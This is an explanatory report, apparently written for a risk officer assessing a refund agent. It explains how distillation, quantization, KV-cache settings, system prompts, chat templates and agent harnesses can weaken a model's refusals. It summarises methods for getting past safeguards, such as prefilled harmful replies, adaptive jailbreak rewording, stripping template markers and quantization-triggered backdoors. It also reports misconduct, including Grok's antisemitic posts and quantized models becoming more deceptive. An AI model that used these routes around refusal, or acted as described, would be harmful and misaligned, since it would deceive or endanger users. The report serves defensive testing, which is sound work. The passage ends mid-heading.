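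A student model can't learn Anthropic's host-side safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, from Claude's answers. But it can train on Claude's refusals, because they are text like any other answer.

A model trained on Claude's answers may not learn to refuse, because those answers may include few refusals. Some online critics reasonably asked how copying a model that refuses could produce one that doesn't, and one had supposed that Anthropic tolerated distillation because it would make competitors' models safer. But by Anthropic's account, the campaigns mostly sought coding, tool use and reasoning, where Claude would rarely have had a reason to refuse. Training on such answers could weaken a student's existing refusal, as harmless data did in the Dolly experiments. Even if the companies had collected refusals, the o1-mini experiment suggests that finished answers are an unreliable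 way to pass them on.

Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, which trains a student model to give answers that score well rather than to copy Claude's style of answering. It also reports that DeepSeek asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek could presumably have used distillation to teach them to avoid dangerous requests too.

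Anthropic's announcement includes no safety tests of any distilled model, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Its claim about refusal is plausible but unproven. Outsiders can measure how often a released model refuses. To learn how distillation affected the model, they would also need the version from before distillation, and they would have to separate the effect of distillation from that of any safety training the developer added later.

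In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) put the point differently, stating that distilled models "have, in practice, been released without proportionally robust safeguards". It also accuses Zhipu of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models. The statement about safeguards concerns how companies release their models, so it could be true even if a student model had learned every one of Claude's refusals. It is also easier to check than what a student has learned, since anyone can see whether a developer has published the weights and what protections it describes.

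How much copying takes place is a separate question from how it affects safety. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the issue complex and notes that OpenAI made a similar accusation about hidden reasoning when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Anthropic now restricts access to Claude's reasoning and says the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower" than before, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The restriction limits what future student models can learn but doesn't change the models that companies have already trained.

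If the refund company is considering a model from one of the accused developers, Claude's safety results are not evidence of that model's safety, whether or not the accusation is true. The officer should test the model's refusals directly and assume it comes without filters or monitoring.

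## Test the quantized copy that will be shipped

The officer has so far tested 16-bit weights. The company will quantize the model to fit it on a cheaper machine, so the weights that handle customers' claims will differ from the ones she tested. Studies disagree about how quantization affects refusal, with some reporting large losses and others almost none. Companies often treat the step as harmless because a quantized copy scores nearly as well as the original on ordinary tests.

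### How rounding in groups works

The simplest method divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own evenly spaced set of allowed values. With $b$ bits per weight there are $2^b$ values, so the step between them is

$$s = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^b - 1}$$

where $w_{\max}$ and $w_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest weights in the group. Each weight then moves to the nearest allowed value.

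When a group of four weights, −0.30, −0.07, 0.11 and 0.45, is rounded to 4 bits, its range of 0.75 is divided into 15 steps of 0.05. The file stores the step numbers 0, 5, 8 and 15, which the software converts back to −0.30, −0.05, 0.10 and 0.45. The two middle weights have moved by 0.02 and 0.01.

If the last weight were 4.20 instead, the step would be 0.30 and both middle weights would round to 0.00. One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group, so smaller groups limit how many weights it affects.

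Small groups also take up more space, because each group's step and lowest value must be stored to reverse the rounding. In one common format, each group of 64 weights shares a 16-bit scale (the step) and a 16-bit offset (the lowest value). The group takes 64 × 4 + 16 + 16 = 288 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. Groups of 32 take 5 bits per weight. At 4.5 bits, a "4-bit" model with 100 billion weights takes up about 56 gigabytes, not 50.

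Two quantized copies of a model can use the same number of bits per weight but contain different values. AWQ and GPTQ run sample text through the model to help choose the rounded values. Q4_K_M is another 4-bit scheme, from the GGUF family of formats that people use with llama.cpp to run models on their own computers.

### Good quality scores can hide lost refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with 1 to 7 billion weights. In ten combinations, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the quality score rose, held steady or fell by at most about 2 points.

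| Format | Copies tested | Kept quality but lost refusal | Largest change in refusal, by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 3 bits (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, 2 bits (Q2_K) | 6 | 2 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The other six combinations were the uncompressed baselines. The largest changes measured by the judge are smaller than the headline losses, which appear to come from matching refusal phrases. Even so, none of the ten cases changed category when a second judge model relabelled 11,470 answers.

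The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ, where refusal fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8.5. It isn't obvious how rounding could improve a model that much, so something else may have differed between the two runs. Kadadekar also ran the AWQ and GPTQ copies in different software from the GGUF copies. The results are a good reason to distrust the AWQ and GPTQ copies that were tested, but they don't show that those rounding methods are inherently worse than GGUF's.

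Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. In every pair, better quality went with better safety in some models and worse in others, so no quality threshold would have worked for all six models. Internal measurements didn't help either. In the AWQ and GPTQ copies, the refusal direction stayed almost the same as in the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.97.

The wording of refusals was more informative. Copies that lost refusal tended to begin their remaining refusals with more varied wording. An index of such changes flagged all ten cases and rated 23 of the 45 compressed copies as low-risk. But Kadadekar set the index's thresholds using these same copies, so the officer could use it to decide which copies to test first, but not to decide which to skip.

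### Two 4-bit copies that changed in opposite directions

Kaya's November 2026 experiment tested the chat models Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. In one test, each model received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and continued the reply. In the other, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts, written to get round refusal, and wrote its replies from the start. An AI judge labelled the replies.

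Kaya first measured how often the labels changed for 8-bit copies, which predict text almost exactly as the originals do. When the reply had already begun, 65% to 93% of the 8-bit replies differed from the original's in at least one token, and the judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of requests. But these changes mostly cancelled out, and no model's overall rate moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. Roughly twice as many labels changed for the 4-bit copies. The table shows how far their rates moved, in percentage points.

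| What the 4-bit copy does | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues a harmful reply that has begun | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Complies with a jailbreak prompt | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Of these six changes, only the 10.3-point fall and Qwen2.5's 6.2-point rise, from 18.0% to 24.2%, were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Measured by human labels, Qwen2.5's rise was 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6.0 to 33.4. The software cut replies off after 128 tokens, and Kaya, the only human labeller, counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver harmful content, while the judge tended to count only replies that contained it. So the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

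Llama's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, but the copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%). The result for harmless requests is tentative because Kaya hadn't planned the comparison in advance and it used only 210 prompts. If the result holds, the copy had become more likely to refuse a style of writing rather than better at recognising harm, and a refund agent like this might turn away honest customers who phrase their claims oddly.

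### Why the specific rounding error mattered

Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects by comparing the real rounding error with the random errors of equal size described earlier, and with reversed, halved and doubled copies of the real error.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B, reply already begun | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
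| Average of six random errors of the same size | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real error with every sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

A simple approximation accounts for this pattern. Let $f$ measure the model's tendency to comply, and let $g_i$ be how strongly that tendency responds to weight $i$. If rounding changes weight $i$ by $E_i$, and $a$ scales the whole error up or down, then

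$$f(W + aE) - f(W) \approx a\sum_i g_i E_i$$

Suppose a model's compliance has a sensitivity of 1 to one weight and −1 to another. Errors of 0.02 and −0.02 in those weights change compliance by 0.04, while equally large errors of 0.02 and 0.02 cancel out. Over a whole model, random errors are as likely to raise compliance as to lower it, so their average effect is close to zero. A particular rounding error has a fixed pattern, so enlarging it increases its effect and flipping its signs reverses the effect.

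The fit isn't perfect. Neither reversed error had a statistically significant effect on its own, although both effects differed clearly from the real error's. Three of Llama's six random errors were shuffled versions of the real one, and these lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average, nearly half the real effect. So part of Llama's shift may come from something more general than the error's exact pattern.

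Other formats round the same weights differently, and their effects differed too.

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5 3B, reply already begun | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, groups of 64 | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | Copy failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

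Q4_K_M did not significantly change either model's rate. Its extra half bit per weight doesn't explain this for Qwen2.5, because another copy at 5 bits per weight, quantized in groups of 32, still raised that model's rate by 4.1 points.

A copy's accuracy at predicting ordinary text was no better a guide to its safety. MXFP4 reduced Qwen2.5's prediction accuracy more than any other usable format did, but did not make it more likely to continue harmful replies. Applying half the rounding error to Llama hardly changed its predictions but reduced its compliance by 5.8 points. The MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5 also failed to stop in 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts and invented the user's next message, a fault that no refusal test would catch. A refund agent with this fault could act on something the customer never wrote.

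### Deception can change more than refusal

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared how quantization affected several abilities and safeguards in Qwen3 4B, using 300 prompts per test. Quantizing to 4 bits with a basic method raised the model's compliance with deceptive requests from 42.7% to 53.7% and with harmful requests from 14.7% to 19.0%, while its score for following clear instructions fell by only 1 point. With AWQ, compliance with deceptive requests rose by 2.7 points, but compliance with harmful requests fell by 3.7 points.

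If the two versions' answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 8 points for the deception result and 6 for the refusal result. So only the 11-point rise in deception is clearly larger than its margin of error. However, Kaya found a similar 3.8-point rise in harmful compliance on the same refusal benchmark with a closely related model. The officer should test honesty separately from refusal, because a refund agent that still refuses fraud could have become more willing to mislead a customer.

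Agnihotri and colleagues also show how compression can make a refusal score hard to interpret. Quantizing the smaller Qwen3 1.7B to 4 bits raised its measured fulfilment of harmful requests from 56.7% to 77.6%, but it also raised the share of incoherent replies from 3% to 42%. When asked for an insult, for example, the model repeated the same few words. Someone has to read the replies to find out how many contain usable harmful help.

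### Why the studies disagree

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found much less damage than Kadadekar. They tested nine models from six families, and for seven of the models the 4-bit AWQ copy's attack success rate was no higher than the original's. The clearest loss was in SmolLM3 3B, which had the weakest safeguards before quantization and whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

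AWQ copies did badly in Kadadekar's study and mostly well in this one, so knowing the format isn't enough to tell how a copy will do. Kaya's results suggest this is partly because each copy has its own rounding error, and the same method can push two models in different directions. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) also found that each method's effect depended on the model.

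The measured safety loss also depends on the test. When Kaya sent plain harmful requests and let Qwen2.5 begin its own reply, 4-bit quantization raised the rate from 1.6% to 4.3%, less than half the increase seen when the test supplied the start of the reply. With jailbreak prompts, the rate did not change significantly, so a study that used only those prompts could have missed the loss.

Comparing a quantized copy with the original under different sampling settings can exaggerate the safety lost to quantization. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack success rate of 42.4% for a 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama 2 7B and 0.3% for the original. But the 42.4% comes from the least favourable of several sampling settings, and the original's rate with that setting was already 25.1%. Quantization therefore accounts for about 17 points of the difference, which is still a large loss.

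Some quantization methods, such as QLoRA, also train the model, so their results mix the effects of rounding and fine-tuning. After QLoRA training on harmless conversations, Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 42.3% at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8 bits. Using 8 bits instead of 4 made almost no difference, so the training probably caused most of the loss of safety. After training on ten harmful examples, the rates were 85.3% and 83.2%. A company that quantizes this way should also run the tests for fine-tuning.

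Most of the evidence indicates that 8-bit rounding alone is fairly safe and that the risk grows below 4 bits. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) found that 8-bit copies kept their safety while 4-bit copies tended to lose some. Taken together, the studies don't establish that 4-bit rounding generally preserves safety or that it generally weakens it.

### Larger models and the software that runs them

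There is little direct evidence on refusal after weight quantization in models with more than 10 billion weights. Kaya's largest model had 4 billion, and Kadadekar makes no claim about models of 13 billion or more. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models with 7 to 70 billion weights on ordinary web text. The errors from different 3- and 4-bit methods had an average correlation of 0.82, so the same texts tended to have larger errors whichever method the researchers used. An average score could hide similar weaknesses on particular inputs in a large model, but the study didn't test refusal.

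The best evidence on refusal in larger models concerns quantization of the key-value cache, where the software keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The software can store this cache in fewer bits without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) measured how many of a model's original refusals turned into compliance when the cache was quantized.

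With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting ordinary text, rose by only 3%. The 24-billion-weight Mistral Small kept its refusals at 4 bits, but the 47-billion-weight Mixtral lost 10.2%. At 2 bits, the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 lost 98.4%. Size seems to help in some families, but an assessor can't rely on it as a safeguard.

Ordinary server settings can also make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. In the widely used serving program vLLM, one 8-bit cache format turned 30.3% of Qwen2.5 7B's refusals into compliance, and a more precise 8-bit format turned 7.1%. Two servers can therefore run the same file and refuse different requests. For Qwen2.5 7B with a 4-bit cache, keeping the first two layers' cache at 16 bits cut the loss of refusals from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory.

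### Repairing a quantized copy

Q-resafe, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses the original model to repair its quantized copy. Both models answer the same prompts, and further training makes the copy favour the original's answers over its own. To preserve the copy's usefulness, the method changes only the weights that seem most important for safety. It scores each weight $w$ by

$$I(w) = \left| w \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} \right|$$

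where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a set of calibration answers. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero.

On a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 7B, updating the most important 60% of weights reduced the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8% and took 1.2 hours on a GPU. Updating only the top 20% took half an hour and left the rate at 13.9%. The weights that matter most evidently make up a large share of the model.

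For AWQ, Chen and colleagues used a version without training, which keeps the important weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest. With the least favourable sampling setting, the rate fell from 42.4% to 25.0%, about the same as the original's 25.1%. Keeping those weights at 16 bits could use up much of the space that quantization saved. If 60% of the weights stay at 16 bits and the others use 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight.

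Chen and colleagues tested only two older models with about 7 billion weights each. A repaired copy also needs a full retest. Using a different format or 8 bits per weight may be simpler than repairing the copy if the machine has enough memory.

### Test the exact file in the software that will run it

The officer should run the paired comparison on the exact file the company will ship, using the runtime (the software that serves the model) and cache settings that customers will use. The baseline should be the 16-bit version of the company's own model, after any fine-tuning or distillation. Comparing the quantized copy with the developer's original would mix the effects of quantization with those of the earlier changes.

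The test should include cases where the reply has already begun harmfully, as well as honesty tests and harmless requests written in unusual styles. Temperature also matters, because Prasad and Pal found that higher temperatures made some models' decisions much less stable, even when the average attack success rate barely changed. If the developer removed dangerous knowledge from a finished model, the officer should retest for that knowledge, because quantization can bring it back.

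If the company tries several formats and picks the one with the best result, the officer should confirm the choice on prompts that weren't used to make it. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, 4-bit Qwen3 4B complied 10.0 points more often than the original, but on the 400 new prompts the difference was 3.8 points. If a file looks unusually safe in the first round, that result may also be partly due to luck.

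Many companies download a file that someone else has quantized. They should find out which original model it came from, which method and sample data its maker used, and whether any training took place. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues showing that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once someone quantizes it, so even perfect results for the 16-bit weights would not rule out this attack.

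A supplier may instead offer a benchmark score, perhaps with a statement that the copy retains 99% of the original's quality. The score can help the company decide whether the copy handles refunds well enough, but the officer should never accept it in place of a safety test. The officer should repeat the comparison after any change to the format, runtime or cache settings, even if the model's name and number of bits stay the same.

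## Check the system prompt and chat template

Once the weights are final, the company writes a system prompt that tells the agent to handle refund claims politely, keep customers' details private and decline anything that looks like fraud. Anyone with access to the prompt can edit it in a minute, and the edit affects every later conversation.

A system prompt works because a model computes each new token from all the text before it. An instruction to decline fraud makes refusal more likely without changing any weights, and its effect ends when someone deletes it. Training determines how much priority the prompt has over other text. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the usual order as the system prompt, the user, the earlier conversation and then tool results. Developers train models to follow this order, but *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes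 that tests of commercial models have found this behavior brittle. A model may follow a user's request over a conflicting system prompt. Since the model learned this order in training, as it learned refusal, fine-tuning or quantization could weaken it too. The officer should therefore test the prompt on the company's own copy, even if it worked on the original.

*Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the provider of a closed model sets rules that its customers can't override. The customers add their own instructions, and neither side sees everything the other has written. A company that runs its own copy of open weights has no such provider, so it has to supply any safety text itself.

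### A safety prompt mainly makes a model readier to refuse

A model may refuse more harmful requests because it separates them better from harmless ones, or because it refuses more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, distinguished these effects with two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $F$ is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

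$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discriminability, $d'$, is higher when refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion, $c$, is lower when the model refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with 72 system prompts and without one. The prompts had eight different aims, such as answering directly or refusing harmful requests, and three levels of detail. The table shows the average results for each level of detail and the refusal rates they imply.

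| Detail in the prompt | $d'$ | $c$ | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a priority | 2.36 | 0.506 | 75.0% | 4.6% |
| Also states when it applies | 2.35 | 0.435 | 77.0% | 5.4% |
| Also says what to do in unclear cases | 2.41 | 0.363 | 80.0% | 5.8% |

More detailed prompts made models refuse more readily, but the differences in how well models told unsafe requests from safe ones (discriminability) were small enough to be due to chance. The aim of the prompt also affected how readily models refused (the criterion, where lower means readier) much more than it affected discriminability. All 13 models refused more readily with prompts about refusing (average criterion 0.302) than with prompts about answering (0.553). For a model of average discriminability, switching from answering prompts to refusing prompts would raise refusals of unsafe requests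 from about 74% to 81%, and of safe requests from 4% to 7%.

Discriminability, or how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, depended mostly on the model. It ranged from 0.98 to 3.02 among the ten open-weight models, which all received the same 850 requests. If fine-tuning has reduced a model's discriminability, a stricter prompt will probably restore some refusals of harmful requests only by making the model refuse more harmless ones too.

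The prompts also changed other behaviour. Prompts about clarification raised the share of replies that asked a clarifying question from 32.3% to 47.4%. Prompts about untrusted text raised the share that explicitly treated quoted material as data, not instructions, only from 0.23% to 0.96%. The second result is hard to interpret because models may treat quoted material as data without saying so. The labels are also imperfect, since a human checker agreed with only 72 of 105.

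*PsychoSafe* (2026) found a similar trade-off in Qwen3.5 27B. With a safety prompt, the model refused 78.5% of 200 unsafe requests, up from 59.0% (39 more requests), but it also refused 24.0% of 250 safe requests that sound unsafe, up from 13.2% (27 more). By the formulas above, discriminability rose only from 1.34 to 1.50, while the criterion fell from 0.44 to −0.04. A copy with extra safety training refused 3.6% to 9.2% of the safe requests whether it had the safety prompt, a neutral one or none, so its low rate of mistaken refusals came mostly from the weights.

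How much a safety prompt affects harmless requests also depends on the task and the model. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a safety prompt made models refuse more harmless questions about images (Qwen3-VL refused 43.7% in one set) but had little effect when the task was to locate something in the image. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that a safety prompt made all three tested models safer, but its effect on harmless requests about sensitive subjects varied.

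### How an old instruction changed Grok

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update to "an upstream code path" that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. xAI said the update was active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the update had accidentally added an outdated instruction to the system prompt. This made Grok imitate the way people wrote on X, even when their posts were extremist.

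By this account, the prompt was the immediate cause, but a software update had added the instruction to it. Someone who had approved the prompt file could have missed the change, because the text the software sent to the model differed from the file.

The model may still have contributed, because how readily a model adopts an extremist tone depends partly on its training. Another model might have behaved better with the same instruction. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI described what had changed, but outsiders didn't have the weights, so they couldn't test its account by running the same model with both prompts. xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

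Later that month, xAI used a prompt to correct a fault in Grok 4. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model searched the web when asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme, and that when asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis, and The Decoder (2025) reports that the company was also working on a fix to the underlying model. Until that fix arrived, the correction depended on the prompt, so the same weights with a different prompt might still have had the fault.

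### DeepSeek's app and its downloaded weights

When a developer offers both an app and downloadable weights, an assessor can compare them to see which behaviour comes from the weights. Researchers have studied this closely for DeepSeek, whose models restrict answers on subjects politically sensitive in China. Political restrictions differ from safety refusals, but either can come from a filter or from training.

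Some of DeepSeek's restrictions come from filters outside the model. When DW asked the chatbot about Taiwan, it wrote an answer, then replaced it seconds later with "Let's talk about something else." A model can't delete text that is already on the user's screen, so other software must have removed the answer. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) examined the traffic between users' browsers and five Chinese chat services, including DeepSeek's. It found filters on users' questions, models' answers and web searches. The question filters were very consistent, the answer filters much less so. Some nearly complete answers reached the user's computer before the service blocked them.

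DeepSeek's API also filtered some requests. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used it to ask R1 about 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had suppressed articles. The service blocked 4 requests and returned blank replies to 8 more. For another 72 topics, R1's reasoning addressed the subject but its final answer used none of the key terms. Training could explain these omissions, but the researchers didn't know whether DeepSeek applied a filter between the reasoning and the answer.

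Evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, suggest that other restrictions are in the weights. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate for DeepSeek V3.1 at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. It notes that the weights run locally, which points to training rather than an external filter. The difference between languages was larger for Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese open-weight model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that it agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and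 7% in English.

NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results openly promotes American AI, but academic researchers also found restrictions in the weights. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected 10,030 English questions that R1 would not answer properly and that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 answered 97.3% of them with a stock statement favourable to China and openly refused only 2.7%, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the restrictions. When the same questions were translated, the restrictions appeared in 99.6% of answers in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

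Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, got a different result. They put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to R1 on DeepSeek's own service and to a copy that Amazon hosted. Only the version on DeepSeek's service differed significantly from other companies' models. Similarly, Meta's chatbot stood out on questions about Meta, while the company's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick did not.

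The two studies used different questions, and the hosts may have used different templates, system prompts or filters. The evidence that R1's weights contain restrictions is fairly strong, because DeepSeek's filters can't affect a copy that someone else runs. But the Amazon result suggests that these restrictions don't appear in every deployment. An assessor can't assume that two services will behave alike just because they list the same model.

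The comparison also requires the same weights, and a distilled model's weights differ from the original's. Fortune (2025) ran a small distilled version of R1 on a laptop, and it answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and the suppression of Uyghurs. Naseh and colleagues found restrictions in at most 0.3% of answers from six such models, so testing one of them reveals little about R1. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders can't clearly separate the behaviour of a closed model's weights from that of external filters.

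### A wrong chat template can weaken refusal

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models come to associate the chat template's markers, such as those between the user's message and the assistant's reply, with refusal. If the software omits the markers, the model may continue a harmful request much as a base model would. Omitting them also removes the boundary between the system prompt and the user's message, which could weaken the system prompt's authority.

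*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives examples in which STAR-1, a safety-trained model, refused harmful requests in its usual template but complied when the researchers removed the markers. A model they trained to respond consistently with and without the markers refused in both cases. Selected examples can't show how often this happens, but Guo and colleagues measured a large effect in their repaired copies of Llama 2. With one repair method, the attack success rate was 3.1% when the defender's template matched the one used in the harmful training and 46.3% when the defender used a bare format.

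A wrong template is easy to miss because the model may still write fluent replies. Many model files include a template, so someone who repackages the weights can also change it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) recommends controlling who writes the template and checking where it came from. Templates can add text as well as markers, and this can also improve safety. In the paper's tests, putting safety text in both the template and the system prompt raised refusal of malicious requests by an average of 12.5%, and the models refused none of the harmless requests. Those requests may have been easier to recognise as harmless than the ones in *PsychoSafe*, which sound unsafe.

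### Record the text and test without it

The officer should first check that the model is running correctly. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, NIST ran the model on cloud machines with the developer's recommended system prompt and settings. It then reproduced the developer's published score on a science test to rule out configuration errors. The officer can likewise try to reproduce a published refusal result using the original weights. If the results don't match, a wrong template is one possible reason.

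The next test is to run the company's copy with its full system prompt, with only the safety text removed, and with no system prompt. Suppose it refuses 380 of 400 harmful requests with the full prompt and 310 without the safety text. At least 70 refusals depend on a few sentences that an editor could delete. The company can still count those refusals in a safety claim about the refund agent if the claim requires the sentences to stay in place. The result without the safety text is better evidence about the weights.

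The officer's record should include:

- The complete text that the model receives, copied from the running system, with a version number. The prompt file alone is not enough, because the software may add to it.
- The chat template, its version and its source.
- Everyone who can edit the prompt, the template or the code that assembles them, and who must approve a change. In May 2025 xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code review to modify Grok, which then made false claims about crimes against white South Africans.
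- The results of all three tests on harmful and harmless requests, in every language that customers use.
- The date of each later edit and the results of the retest, even if the edit was only meant to change the agent's tone.

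## Test the model inside its agent harness

So far the officer has tested what the model writes. In use, the refund agent also reads emails, looks up orders and sends money. Its harness makes this possible without changing the model's weights. Several studies from 2026 compared models in chat and as agents, and often found that a model that refused in chat did not refuse as an agent, even though its weights were the same.

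### What a harness changes

A chat model writes one reply to a question, whereas a harness adds its own instructions and calls the model repeatedly, with a longer text each time. If a customer emails the refund agent to report a missing parcel, the model might look up the order, request the courier's tracking record, check the refund policy and then request an $80 payment, which the harness makes.

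Each of these differences could affect safety. The harness's instructions may emphasise finishing the task, which can compete with the safety text in the system prompt. By the last call, the customer's request is a small part of a long input, and outsiders may have written much of the rest. More calls also give the model more chances to take an unsafe step. If it took one in 1% of calls, independently each time, a task with 20 calls would include at least one 18% of the time. Some harnesses also split a request into parts, so the model never sees the whole request in a single call.

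Giving the model the option to call tools instead of replying may matter even more. A tool call starts with quite different text from a chat reply, usually in a fixed format, so safety training that mainly changed the first few words of replies may do less to prevent a harmful call.

### Five scientific harnesses

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, alone and inside five harnesses for scientific research. They sent each plain request three times and counted a success if any reply gave harmful help. They also ran an adaptive attack, in which software repeatedly rewords a request based on the model's earlier answers. The table shows the attack success rates, including the lowest and highest rates among the five harnesses.

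| Model | Plain requests, model alone | Plain requests, in a harness | Adaptive attack, model alone | Adaptive attack, in a harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2% to 72% | 56% | 36% to 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4% to 50% | 2% | 38% to 60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8% to 28% | 10% | 28% to 66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2% to 4% | 2% | 8% to 30% |

The DrugAgent harness raised GPT-5.2's rate from 2% to 72% on undisguised requests, while the STELLA harness left it at 2%. The 72% is partly due to allowing three attempts, but the average for a single attempt still rose from 1.3% to 50.0%. Newer models resisted plain requests better. GPT-6-Luna's rate didn't rise in any harness, but an officer who tested only plain requests would have missed its losses under the adaptive attack.

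The jump in GPT-5.5's attack success rate from 2% to as much as 60% probably exaggerates the effect of the harness, because the adaptive attack happened to work badly on the model alone. A simple one-off rewording succeeded on 26% of the same requests, and a real attacker would use whichever method worked best. Even so, 60% is more than double 26%. A harness can also lower the success rate, as CACTUS did for GPT-5.2 under the adaptive attack, from 56% to 36%.

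An agent's skill did not predict its safety. STELLA raised GPT-5.2's score on difficult science questions from 62% to 76% without increasing its compliance with plain harmful requests. ChemToolAgent raised the score to 68%, but attack success rose from 2% to 20%. Refusal rates were also sometimes a poor measure of safety. Inside DrugAgent, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 8.7% of plain harmful requests, compared with 46.0% on its own, but it gave harmful help in only 1.3% of replies.

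Lee and colleagues couldn't identify which part of a harness makes attacks more likely to succeed. With GPT-5.5, the adaptive attack succeeded on 56% of requests in the full Biomni harness and on 60% with its tools switched off. Removing STELLA's external tools or its memory changed the rate by only 2 percentage points. This suggests that tool access isn't the main cause, though removing one part of a harness can disrupt the others. The researchers ran the adaptive attack only once for each combination, and no chemist checked whether the harmful answers were correct.

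### Refusing in chat and acting anyway

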